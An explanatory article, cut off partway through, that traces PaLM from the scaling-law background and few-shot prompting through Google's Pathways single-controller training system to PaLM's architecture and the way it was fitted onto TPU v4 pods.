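# PaLM and the Pathways training system: few-shot gains from scaling a dense language model

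## Language models, few-shot prompting and scaling laws

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) is a large language model that Google announced on 4 April 2022. It has 540 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and Google trained it on 6,144 of its own TPU chips with a new software system called Pathways. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 common English-language tests and attributed the gains to its scale. Google followed PaLM with PaLM 2 in May 2023 and the first Gemini models in December 2023. The latest Gemini model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has been on general release since 10 November 2026, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

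Later models have surpassed PaLM's scores, but the model is still interesting as an experiment in scale because Google used a well-established approach to train a much larger model. Judging how much the experiment can prove requires a few terms and one or two formulas.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies differ widely between models. The vocabulary of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's sister company DeepMind, has 32,000 entries. PaLM's vocabulary gives every digit its own token, so 540 becomes three tokens, and Narang and Chowdhery suspect that this helped with arithmetic.

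Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely is each one to come next? Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper on Gopher, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

A program generates text by picking a likely next token, appending it to the input and running the model again. PaLM, GPT-3 and Gopher are decoder-only transformers, a type of network in which each prediction depends only on earlier tokens.

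A language model is trained to predict the next token in real text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The value of −ln(p) is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 2.30 when p is 1/10. Training repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Web pages and books can be used without labeling because the correct token is already in the text. The loss can never reach zero, because even a perfect predictor of English would often be unsure of the next word.

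PaLM is a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in every prediction. A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small gating network picks a few of them for each token. GLaM, a sparse model that Google researchers published in December 2021, has 64 experts in each expert layer and uses two at a time, so only 96.6 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters (8%) act on any one token. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model averaged 68.1 on 29 tests with few-shot prompts, against 65.2 for the dense GPT-3, and used about a third of the training energy. Parameter counts are therefore a poor way to compare dense models with sparse ones. Google moved its Gemini models to the sparse design with Gemini 1.5 in 2024.

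### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a dense transformer a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, which makes a prediction, the network performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss, takes about twice as much computation, so it adds four more. The formula ignores some smaller terms, including part of the computation that grows with the length of the input.

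PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the same figure for PaLM, and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. By this measure, PaLM's training run was eight times the size of GPT-3's, although PaLM has only about three times as many parameters.

### Few-shot prompting

Before GPT-3, the usual way to make a language model do a particular job was fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of labelled examples of that job. Fine-tuning changes the parameters. Prompting leaves them alone: the user writes the task into the model's input, and the model continues the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper on GPT-3, distinguished three settings. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot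 prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, whose input could hold 2,048 tokens. A very short few-shot prompt looks like this:

```
Translate English to French.
bread → pain
river → rivière
house →
```

A model trained on enough French will put most of its probability on "maison". Without the two middle lines, the prompt would be zero-shot.

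"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one it met in training, so the word "learners" claims slightly more than the method guarantees. Sometimes the examples do little more than convey the format. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but a model can't tell from the passage that the missing word should end it, so it also gives probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples and 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples, but only 72.5% with one. The same few-shot format lowered the score of the smallest model in the GPT-3 family by almost 20 points.

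### How a benchmark is scored

Many tests in this literature are multiple choice and do not require the model to write anything. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer as a continuation of the prompt and picks the most probable one, usually after adjusting for length, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability. When the model must write its own answer, the tester compares it with a reference answer, often requiring an exact match.

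Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options, 50% on yes-or-no questions and near zero on free-form answers. A score of 55% is therefore respectable on a four-option test but barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no test.

The other comparison is with models fine-tuned for the task. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with two such systems on three sets of factual questions. One was an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, which, like GPT-3, had to answer from its parameters alone. The other, RAG, could search a collection of documents.

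| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Fine-tuned T5 | Fine-tuned RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 44.5 |

GPT-3 won on TriviaQA and lost on the other two tasks, which was still remarkable for a model not trained on any of the three.

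Scores like these come with two caveats. First, test questions may appear in the training text. Brown and colleagues tried to filter them out, but a bug let some through, and retraining would have cost too much. Their later check found little effect on most tests. Second, they chose the number of examples by trying several on a separate development set, where one existed, and keeping the best. A few-shot score therefore depends on somewhat more labelled data than the prompt contains.

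### The first scaling laws

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues asked how the loss depends on scale. They trained transformers ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss on text held back from training. It fell along smooth curves:

- with parameters N: L ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076
- with dataset size D, in tokens: L ≈ (D₀ / D)^0.095
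- with training compute C: L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.050

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants with no deeper meaning. Each formula holds only while neither of the other two quantities limits performance. For example, a large model trained on a small dataset soon stops improving.

Formulas of this shape are power laws, in which every doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. For parameters the factor is 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so doubling the model's size cuts the loss by about 5%, and making it ten times bigger cuts it by about 16%. These gains are small, but they were very regular, and the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The network's design hardly mattered by comparison. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

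Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as much text. Although data has the larger exponent in the formulas above, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so extra parameters partly substitute for extra text. The field followed this advice for two years, until *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned it, finding that size and text should grow in equal proportion.

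### From GPT-3 to PaLM

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, its average error on the next token, but it was not obvious that reducing that error by a few percent would make a model better at trivia or translation. OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had scored 4% on Natural Questions without fine-tuning. To test the effect of scale, Brown and colleagues trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. The loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks also rose with size, and it rose faster with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot ones.

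GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 and could do things that GPT-2 mostly could not, although OpenAI had added no task-specific training and no major new architectural idea. People concluded that size was the route to few-shot ability, but the evidence was weaker than it looked. Brown and colleagues warned against treating the 42-benchmark average as a rigorous measure, and GPT-3 remained weak at some reading comprehension tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. All eight models also trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rose in step with parameters and the experiment could not separate their effects.

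Other laboratories went on building upward. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, gave the gains that earlier and smaller models had shown with size as their reason for training a model three times as large as GPT-3. The main dense models of the period line up as follows, with compute from the formula above:

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
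|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, the number of parameters triples while the amount of training text stays flat or shrinks, much as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. PaLM has only 2% more parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG but trained on almost three times as many tokens, and so took almost three times the compute. If PaLM does better than Megatron-Turing NLG, parameter count can hardly be the reason. More text, different text or a different training setup could explain the improvement.

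Rae and colleagues tested six models, from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, on 152 tasks. Reading comprehension, fact-checking and the detection of toxic language gained most from scale, while logical and mathematical reasoning gained less. Narang and Chowdhery pointed to the weaker gains in reasoning when they presented PaLM's results on reasoning problems. Researchers also used some of those results to support the stronger claim that certain abilities are "emergent", meaning absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

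## How Pathways runs one program on thousands of chips

Training PaLM took far more arithmetic than one chip could do in a reasonable time, and the model does not fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes each, its 540 billion parameters take up 1,080 gigabytes. The TPUs in one of Google's 2022 tests of Pathways had 16 gigabytes of memory each, so the parameters alone would fill 68 of them. Google therefore had to split the work over many chips and use software to decide which chip does what, and when.

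*Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes the system as a software layer between a researcher's program and the chips. Pathways lets a single program direct every chip, whereas the usual method was to run a separate copy of the program on every machine.

### One copy of the program per machine

A TPU does fast arithmetic but depends on a host, an ordinary computer that sends it work. In Google's tests, each host was connected to four or eight TPUs over PCIe, the standard link inside a computer. TPUs in the same pod exchange numbers over a dedicated network, without going through their hosts. Hosts communicate with each other over the datacenter network, where starting a computation typically takes about ten times as long as over PCIe.

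The usual way to program such a machine is "single program, multiple data", or SPMD. An engineer starts the same program on every host, and each copy handles a different share of the data. JAX, Google's Python library for machine learning, works this way by default. Each copy can launch work only on its own host's TPUs, but that work may include a collective, an operation in which all the chips take part. In an example from an older guide in the JAX documentation, four hosts each control eight TPU cores (the processing units on the chips). Every core contributes 1 to a sum and gets back 32, the total over all four hosts. Training uses a collective of this kind, AllReduce, to add up the parameter adjustments that different chips computed from different pieces of text.

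Engineers call this design multi-controller, because each host controls its own chips and no single machine controls them all. It works only if all the copies perform the same operations in the same order. If one host runs out of training examples and leaves the loop a step early, the other hosts start the next collective and hang, waiting for its contribution. Crashes also spread from one copy to the others. In a demonstration in the JAX documentation on fault tolerance, the user kills one of four copies running side by side, and the other three terminate about ten seconds later.

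The multi-controller design is fast because the instruction to start a computation only has to cross the PCIe link. It works well when every chip does the same job, but poorly for pipelines, where different groups of chips hold different layers, and for mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens to different chips. Programmers who want any communication beyond the standard collectives have to write their own coordination code. A program also has exclusive use of its chips while it runs, so nobody else can use them when they are idle.

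In 2022, JAX programs could not run across more than one pod because they moved all data between chips with collectives, which on TPUs ran only over the dedicated network within each pod. Narang and Chowdhery note that DeepMind had already trained Gopher on several pods of older TPUs. Barham and colleagues claim only that Pathways was the first system designed to train across pods "transparently and efficiently", so that existing JAX code could use several pods without changes. Google's cloud service has since removed the restriction too. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview* describes a compiler that automatically generates the transfers between pods, sending data from chip to host and then over the datacenter network.

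### Earlier systems with one controller

The first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that Google released in 2015, already had a single central controller. The user's program, called the client, built a graph of the whole calculation and sent it to a coordinator, which cut the graph into pieces and gave one to each worker machine. Different machines could do quite different things, and the user had to write only one program.

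TensorFlow's approach was too slow for thousands of chips. The client's instructions had to cross the datacenter network, and a machine began preparing a computation only after the input data had arrived. In a pipeline with many stages, these delays added up.

The graph also grew too large. Engineers split a big computation into shards, one for each chip. If a computation with M shards feeds one with N shards, any of the M may have to send data to any of the N, so a naive graph needs M + N nodes and M × N edges. With 1,000 shards on each side, the graph has 2,000 nodes and a million edges for a single step. TensorFlow wrote out this graph in full, then had to transmit and execute it.

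Barham and colleagues wanted to keep the single controller but remove the delays, because they expected future models to need its flexibility. Three and a half years later, the developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library that had long relied on the multi-controller method, introduced a single-controller system called Monarch. They argued that each machine in a multi-controller program has to decide what to do from a local view of the job, which becomes very hard when parts of the job differ or fail (PyTorch, 2025). Failures are common at scale. A 54-day training run for the Llama 3 models on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours.

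### Following a program through Pathways

Barham and colleagues illustrate the system with a tiny program that uses three functions: *a* doubles its input, *b* adds 1 and *c* halves its input.

```
x = a(v)
y = b(x)
z = a(c(x))
```

If v is the pair [1, 2], then x is [2, 4] and y is [3, 5]. The function *c* turns x back into [1, 2], and *a* doubles that to give z = [2, 4]. Each function runs on its own pair of TPUs, with one number on each chip. As in larger programs, different chips do different work and pass their results to one another.

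**Virtual devices.** The program requests virtual devices, here three sets of two, instead of naming physical chips. It can also set conditions on the type of chip, its location or the layout of the network between chips. A central resource manager tracks the chips in all the islands, the paper's term for pods and similar groups, and assigns a physical chip to each virtual device. Ordinary JAX code that makes no such requests can also run. According to Google Cloud's *Port JAX workloads to Pathways*, JAX then treats every TPU in the job as local, whereas in the multi-controller design each copy of the program can launch work only on the few chips next to it.

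**Compiled functions.** The functions *a*, *b* and *c* are what Barham and colleagues call compiled functions. A compiler translates each one into TPU code, and three conditions hold:

- The type and shape of every input and output are known before the data exist.
- Every loop has a known number of rounds, or at least a maximum.
- Where the function chooses between two branches, both produce the same type of output, and the system reserves enough memory for either.

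Because of these restrictions, Pathways can work out how much memory a function needs before running it. Almost all the heavy computation in machine learning already meets these restrictions. A single compiled function on a TPU can include collectives and run for a long time without help from the host.

**The client.** By default, each call to a function is a separate small Pathways program, so the example would need four exchanges between client and coordinator. The user can instead mark the whole block, and a tracer turns it into one program with a node for each call. The client assigns virtual devices to the functions and registers the functions with the resource manager, and servers start compiling the functions in the background. The client then writes out the program without physical locations. In later steps it fills in the actual chips and adds the necessary transfers, such as copying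 x from the chips that ran *a* to the chips that will run *b* and *c*. It can reuse the result as long as the assignment of chips stays the same, which saves work in training because the same step runs many thousands of times.

In the Pathways graph, each computation is a single node, however many shards it has. If *a* ran on 2,000 chips instead of two, the graph for the example would look the same. A chain of two computations always takes four nodes: the input, the first computation, the second and the result. The shard details are in the messages instead, each labeled with its destination shard. Pathways runs its graphs on Plaque, an existing Google system that worked this way and was already used in many customer-facing services.

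The client saves work in the same way, by keeping one record for an array spread over many chips, where older clients kept one for every piece. Results stay in TPU memory until another computation needs them, and the client holds only a reference. In the example, the numbers in x never go back to the user's machine. TensorFlow sent such intermediate data to the client each time, which made it slow on short computations.

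### Gang scheduling

A TPU runs one program at a time and cannot pause it halfway, so two programs that share chips can deadlock. Suppose programs P and Q both run collectives on chips 1 and 2. If chip 1 starts P's collective while chip 2 starts Q's, each chip waits for the other to join its collective. Neither can pause its program, so both wait forever.

The multi-controller method mostly avoids the problem by giving each program exclusive use of its chips. Pathways is meant to let many programs share chips, so it needs gang scheduling, which treats all the chips in a computation as one group. Each island has a central scheduler that puts the computations from all programs into a single order, and every chip in the island follows it. TensorFlow could enforce an order within one program, though inefficiently, but it did not coordinate the order between programs.

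GPUs can run several computations at once, so they are less prone to this kind of deadlock. Barham and colleagues believe gang scheduling would still make GPU clusters more efficient, but they built and tested Pathways for TPUs.

### Preparing later steps early

Before a chip can start a computation, its host has to reserve memory, agree on a place in the schedule and tell other hosts where to send the data. To show how Pathways speeds this up, Barham and colleagues use an example of three computations, A, B and C, on chips that belong to three different hosts. Each computation needs the result of the one before.

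In the simpler of two methods, host A queues computation A and immediately receives a future, a placeholder for a result that does not exist yet. It passes the future to host B. Host B reserves memory for computation B's input, sends the addresses to host A and does most of the preparation for computation B. When computation A finishes, its output goes over the dedicated network straight into the reserved memory, and host B starts computation B. Hosts B and C then repeat these steps. The pause between two computations is little longer than the data transfer.

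The method works well as long as each computation runs longer than the preparation for the next one. Otherwise, the chips sit idle while the hosts prepare. Pathways avoids this by using the known input and output shapes of compiled functions. Host C can determine the size of its input before host A has queued computation A, so all three hosts can prepare at the same time. The program sends the scheduler one message that describes the whole chain. Barham and colleagues call this parallel asynchronous dispatch.

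Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that every computation runs for 1 millisecond, that its preparation takes 2 milliseconds and that moving data takes no time:

| | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes | Chain of 100 finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts prepare one after another | 3 ms | 5 ms | 7 ms | 201 ms |
| Hosts prepare at the same time | 3 ms | 4 ms | 5 ms | 102 ms |

If each computation ran for 10 milliseconds instead, a chain of 100 would take 1,002 milliseconds with either method. Early preparation therefore matters most for programs made of many short steps. Pathways cannot prepare a computation early when its size depends on results that do not exist yet, so it falls back to the slower method.

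### How much the controller costs

Barham and colleagues measured the overhead of central control by comparing Pathways with multi-controller JAX on the same machines. They first repeated a trivial computation, an AllReduce of a single number followed by one addition, feeding each round's output into the next. When the user's code issued the rounds one at a time, JAX was much faster, and its lead grew with the number of chips. Pathways lost time because its client waited for a reply from the coordinator after every round. When they packed 128 rounds into one compiled function, Pathways matched JAX on up to about 1,000 cores.

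They then made each computation longer until Pathways kept up with JAX. With 16 hosts and 128 TPUs, a computation of 2.3 milliseconds was enough to hide the controller's overhead. With 512 hosts and 2,048 TPUs, it took 35 milliseconds, about 15 times as long for 32 times as many hosts. The two machines had different numbers of TPUs per host, so these two points don't establish a scaling law, but central control clearly needs longer computations on a bigger machine.

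Real training steps proved long enough for Pathways to match JAX. Barham and colleagues trained four sizes of Google's T5 language model with the same code on both systems. Under either system, the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, processed 618,000 tokens a second on 32 cores, and the largest, with 11 billion, processed 84,800 tokens a second on 512 cores. The two middle sizes also ran equally fast on both, and the numerical results were identical. This is good evidence that Pathways doesn't slow training for models of that size. But PaLM has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest T5, and the comparison with JAX on 2,048 TPUs used only the artificial computation.

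Another test concerned pipelines, which the older method handled awkwardly. A pipeline gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers of the network, called a stage, and splits each batch of text into micro-batches. While the second stage works on the first micro-batch, the first stage can start on the next. Some stages stand idle at the beginning, when the later ones have nothing to do yet, and at the end, when the earlier ones have finished. Barham and colleagues trained a decoder-only model with 3 billion parameters in this way, and also without a pipeline:

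| Arrangement | TPU cores | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No pipeline, all cores run the same program | 128 | 125,700 |
| 4 stages, 16 micro-batches | 128 | 133,700 |
| 8 stages, 32 micro-batches | 128 | 132,700 |
| 16 stages, 64 micro-batches | 128 | 131,400 |
| 16 stages, 64 micro-batches | 512 | 507,800 |

Going from 4 pipeline stages to 16 lowered the speed by less than 2%. The number of micro-batches rose in proportion, from 16 to 64. With S stages and M micro-batches, a pass through the pipeline takes M + S − 1 time slots, and each stage is busy for M of them. By this count, each stage is idle 16% of the time with 4 stages (3 of 19 slots) and 19% of the time with 16 stages (15 of 79). If the number of micro-batches had stayed at 16, the idle share would have risen to 48%. The small slowdown therefore depends on the choice of schedule as well as on low overhead in Pathways.

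On 128 cores, all three pipelined versions were about 5% to 6% faster than the version without pipelining, which spent more time on collectives than the pipelined versions lost to idle time. With four times as many cores, the speed was 3.9 times as high. All these runs used Pathways, so they compare ways of dividing a model, not Pathways with another system. Barham and colleagues also trained models across several islands, as PaLM's training required.

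Pathways also lets several users share the same chips. In tests, a single user submitting computations of only 0.33 milliseconds could not keep the TPUs busy, but several users together kept them in use nearly 100% of the time. Switching between programs added no measurable overhead as long as all of them fitted in the chips' memory. The scheduler could also divide the time unevenly, for example giving four users shares in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8. The multi-controller method does not allow this sharing because each program has exclusive use of its chips.

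### What the 2022 version left undone

The system that Barham and colleagues described still lacked much of the promised flexibility. The scheduler started computations in the order they arrived, though a better one might reorder them by expected running time. The resource manager spread work evenly over the available chips and gave every virtual device exactly one physical chip. Separating virtual from physical devices was meant to let Google pause a program or move it to other chips without changing its code, but this was also still only planned. Google Cloud customers now have a version of it. EconoTimes' *Google Makes Cloud Pathways Generally Available in Supported GKE Regions* reported in November 2026 that the service supports planned pauses and lets a training job continue on the remaining chips after a hardware failure.

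The most important gap was data-dependent routing. A dense model updates every parameter on every example, so each step has the same shape and the system can plan it in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of data each chip receives depends on the text, but compiled functions and early preparation rely on known shapes. Engineers had already found ways to fit regular forms of this routing into lockstep programs, and Google had trained the sparse GLaM on a single pod of older TPUs. Barham and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to go further and update different parameters for each word of a sentence or each patch of an image. Plaque could already send messages between an arbitrary subset of shards, which such a model would need, but they left a convenient and fast way to program such routing to future work.

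### From the 2021 vision to a dense model

Sparse models had been central to Pathways from the beginning. 9to5Google's *Google announces next-gen ‘Pathways’ AI architecture* (2021) reported that Google presented Pathways on 28 October 2021 as a plan for a new kind of AI model. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, made the announcement. In Google's *Introducing Pathways*, he criticized existing AI because engineers trained a new model from scratch for almost every task, most models handled only one kind of input, such as text or images, and most models were dense, so the whole network was active even for an easy question. He proposed a single model that would learn thousands or millions of tasks, take in text, images and sound, and use only the relevant parts of the network each time.

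Dean cited two of Google's sparse models, GShard and Switch Transformer, in his case against dense models. He wrote that they used less than a tenth of the energy expected of dense models of similar size and were just as accurate. Comparing models by size favors sparse ones, so GLaM's energy saving over GPT-3 is a fairer measure of the advantage, and it is still large.

PaLM, the first model that Google trained at large scale with Pathways, matched little of this description because it is dense and reads only text. Narang and Chowdhery nevertheless presented it as a step toward the vision. PaLM did handle many tasks with one set of parameters, as Dean had hoped, but GPT-3 had done so in 2020 without Pathways.

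Google began with a dense model for practical reasons. The 2022 system could plan every step of a dense model in advance, and a known recipe made it easier to tell a fault in the new software from a fault in the model. But PaLM therefore made little use of what set Pathways apart from a lockstep system. The feature of Pathways that mattered for PaLM was its ability to run one training job on two pods. Google's later models came closer to the original plan. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud*, the company uses Pathways to train its Gemini models, which are now sparse.

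## How PaLM was built and trained across two pods

PaLM, which Google trained across two pods, is a decoder-only transformer like GPT-3, with several changes to the architecture. *Transformer models* (Amatriain, Sankar and colleagues, 2024), a catalog of such networks, lists parallel layers, multi-query attention, rotary positions, SwiGLU activations, no biases, a single token table for input and output, and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Other researchers had already tried most of these changes on smaller models. Some make the network faster or cheaper to run, and others should make it slightly more accurate.

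### Attention and feed-forward parts

PaLM is a transformer that turns each token into a vector, a list of 18,432 numbers, and passes the vectors through 118 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

In the usual design, the feed-forward part starts from the result of the attention part. In PaLM, both parts start from the same input x. Leaving out a rescaling step, the two designs are:

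- usual: y = x + Attention(x), then output = y + FeedForward(y)
- PaLM: output = x + Attention(x) + FeedForward(x)

In the parallel version, the feed-forward part can't use a layer's attention output until the next layer. But the chips can merge several matrix multiplications into fewer, larger ones, which run more efficiently, and they need one round of communication per layer instead of the usual two. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), a Google study of how to run PaLM, found that a version with the usual layers took 14% longer to generate each token on 64 chips. That test covered only text generation, but Narang and Chowdhery also credit parallel layers with part of PaLM's training speed.

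For each token, an attention head computes three short vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. PaLM has 48 heads, and each query, key and value has 256 numbers. PaLM uses multi-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but all 48 share one set of keys and values, whereas in ordinary multi-head attention each head also has its own keys and values.

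Sharing keys and values across attention heads helps mainly after training, when the model generates text. For each new token, the model has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory. Pope and colleagues calculate that a model of PaLM's size with ordinary attention would need a 3-terabyte cache to handle 512 texts of 2,048 tokens at once, three times the memory its parameters take. PaLM stores 2 × 256 numbers per token in each layer, so at two bytes per number the cache for the same texts takes about 127 gigabytes.

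The saving also depends on how engineers spread the cache over the chips. Pope and colleagues ran 128 texts at a time on 64 chips and allowed the cache 30% of the memory. With ordinary attention, the cache had room for texts of up to 1,320 tokens. With shared keys and values, the limit was 660 tokens when every chip held a copy of them, and 43,000 when each chip kept the cache for only a few of the texts.

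### Positions, gates and biases

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs some way to mark positions. Rotary positions do this by rotation. The network treats a query or key as a series of number pairs, each of which is an arrow in a plane, and turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take a query arrow at angle α and a key arrow at angle β, at positions m and n. If each position adds an angle θ, the comparison between the two depends on

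cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

The formula depends only on the distance m − n, so a word two places back has the same effect at the start of a text as at the end. Different pairs of numbers use different values of θ, so some respond to short distances and others to long ones.

SwiGLU is a kind of feed-forward part with a gate. An ordinary feed-forward part multiplies the vector by one matrix to make it longer, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to bring the vector back to its original length. SwiGLU computes two long vectors and multiplies them together number by number before shortening the result:

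FeedForward(x) = (Swish(xW₁) × xW₂) W₃, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish turns 4 into 3.93 and −4 into −0.07, so a strongly negative number in the first vector reduces the matching number in the second to almost zero. Noam Shazeer, who later worked on PaLM, reported in 2020 that gates of this kind improved transformer quality at equal size and computation.

Many networks add constants called biases after each matrix multiplication, so a layer computes xW + b. PaLM omits them and computes xW. This saves almost no memory, since one of PaLM's feed-forward matrices has 1.36 billion entries and its bias would have at most 73,728. Engineers usually omit biases because large models train more stably without them.

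These dimensions, which Pope and colleagues list, are enough to reconstruct PaLM's size:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × 18,432 × 73,728 × 118 layers | 481.1 billion |
| Queries and attention output | 2 × 18,432 × (48 × 256) × 118 layers | 53.5 billion |
| Shared keys and values | 2 × 18,432 × 256 × 118 layers | 1.1 billion |
| Token table | 256,000 × 18,432 | 4.7 billion |
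| Total | | 540.4 billion |

Almost nine-tenths of PaLM's parameters are in the feed-forward layers, including 160 billion in the extra matrix for the gate. Giving each attention head its own keys and values, with vectors of the same length, would have added 52 billion parameters.

### Vocabulary and training text

PaLM's vocabulary has eight times as many entries as Gopher's. A small vocabulary built mostly from English text breaks words in other languages into many short pieces, so the same passage becomes longer and takes more computation to process. The extra entries add little to the model's size, because the whole token table holds less than 1% of the parameters.

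Narang and Chowdhery call the vocabulary "lossless" because the model can recover the original text exactly. It keeps all spaces and line breaks, which matter in program code, and splits characters that have no entry into bytes. It also splits every number into digits. A vocabulary with longer number tokens might store 540 as one token and 5,407 as two, so the tokens would not show each digit's place value. With single digits, the last token of a whole number is always the ones digit.

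According to Amatriain and colleagues, PaLM's 780 billion training tokens came from filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles, social media conversations and source code in 24 programming languages. Languages other than English made up 22% of the text, and code made up 5%. If those shares refer to tokens, they amount to about 170 billion tokens of non-English text and 39 billion of code.

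Google trained three sizes of PaLM on this amount of text. Wei and colleagues give the compute for each:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 780 billion | 98 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 62 billion | 780 billion | 13 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Each step up in model size multiplies the compute by eight or nine. The largest model got far less training text per parameter than the others, which became an issue when Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that training text should grow in proportion to model size.

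### Fitting the model into memory

PaLM ran on TPU v4 chips, each with 32 gibibytes (about 34 gigabytes) of memory, so just storing its 1,080 gigabytes of parameters takes 32 chips.

Training takes more memory than storing the parameters alone. The backward pass produces gradients, which add one number per parameter, and Adam, a widely used method for adjusting the parameters, keeps two running averages for each. With the parameters themselves, that makes four sets of 540 billion numbers. Even at two bytes per number, they take up 4,320 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 126 chips. The intermediate results of the forward pass need additional memory.

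A pod has more than enough memory for PaLM. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a full pod of 4,096 chips, grouped into 64 blocks of 64. PaLM used 6,144 chips, or 3,072 in each of its two pods, which left over a quarter of each pod.

A job of 3,072 chips is much easier to run than one of 4,096 because it can run while some hosts are down. Each host controls four TPUs, so a full pod of 4,096 chips needs 1,024 hosts. Jouppi and colleagues assume that each host is available between 99.0% and 99.9% of the time. If hosts fail independently, the chance that all 1,024 are working is 36% at 99.9% availability and about 0.003% at 99.0%. A job of 3,072 chips needs only 48 of the pod's 64 blocks, and even at 99.0% availability, about 54 blocks have all their hosts working on average. Optical switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to redirect light between fibers, connect whichever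 blocks are healthy into one network.

### One training step

PaLM's training combined data parallelism, in which copies of the model process different examples and then combine their updates, with model parallelism, in which several chips share one copy of the model.

A small matrix multiplication shows how chips can share a model. Suppose two chips have to multiply a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (5, 6). Chip 1 holds the first column, (1, 3), and multiplies it by 5 to get (5, 15). Chip 2 holds the second column, (2, 4), and multiplies it by 6 to get (12, 24). The chips then add these partial results over the network to get the answer, (17, 39). Chips that share a model have to communicate like this in every layer, so they need a fast connection.

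The way engineers cut up the matrices matters too. Pope and colleagues compared two layouts for the feed-forward part. If they cut each matrix along one side only, communication takes the same time however many chips share the work. If they cut along both sides, the time falls with the square root of the number of chips:

- one side: time = 2V / bandwidth
- both sides: time = 8V / (√chips × bandwidth)

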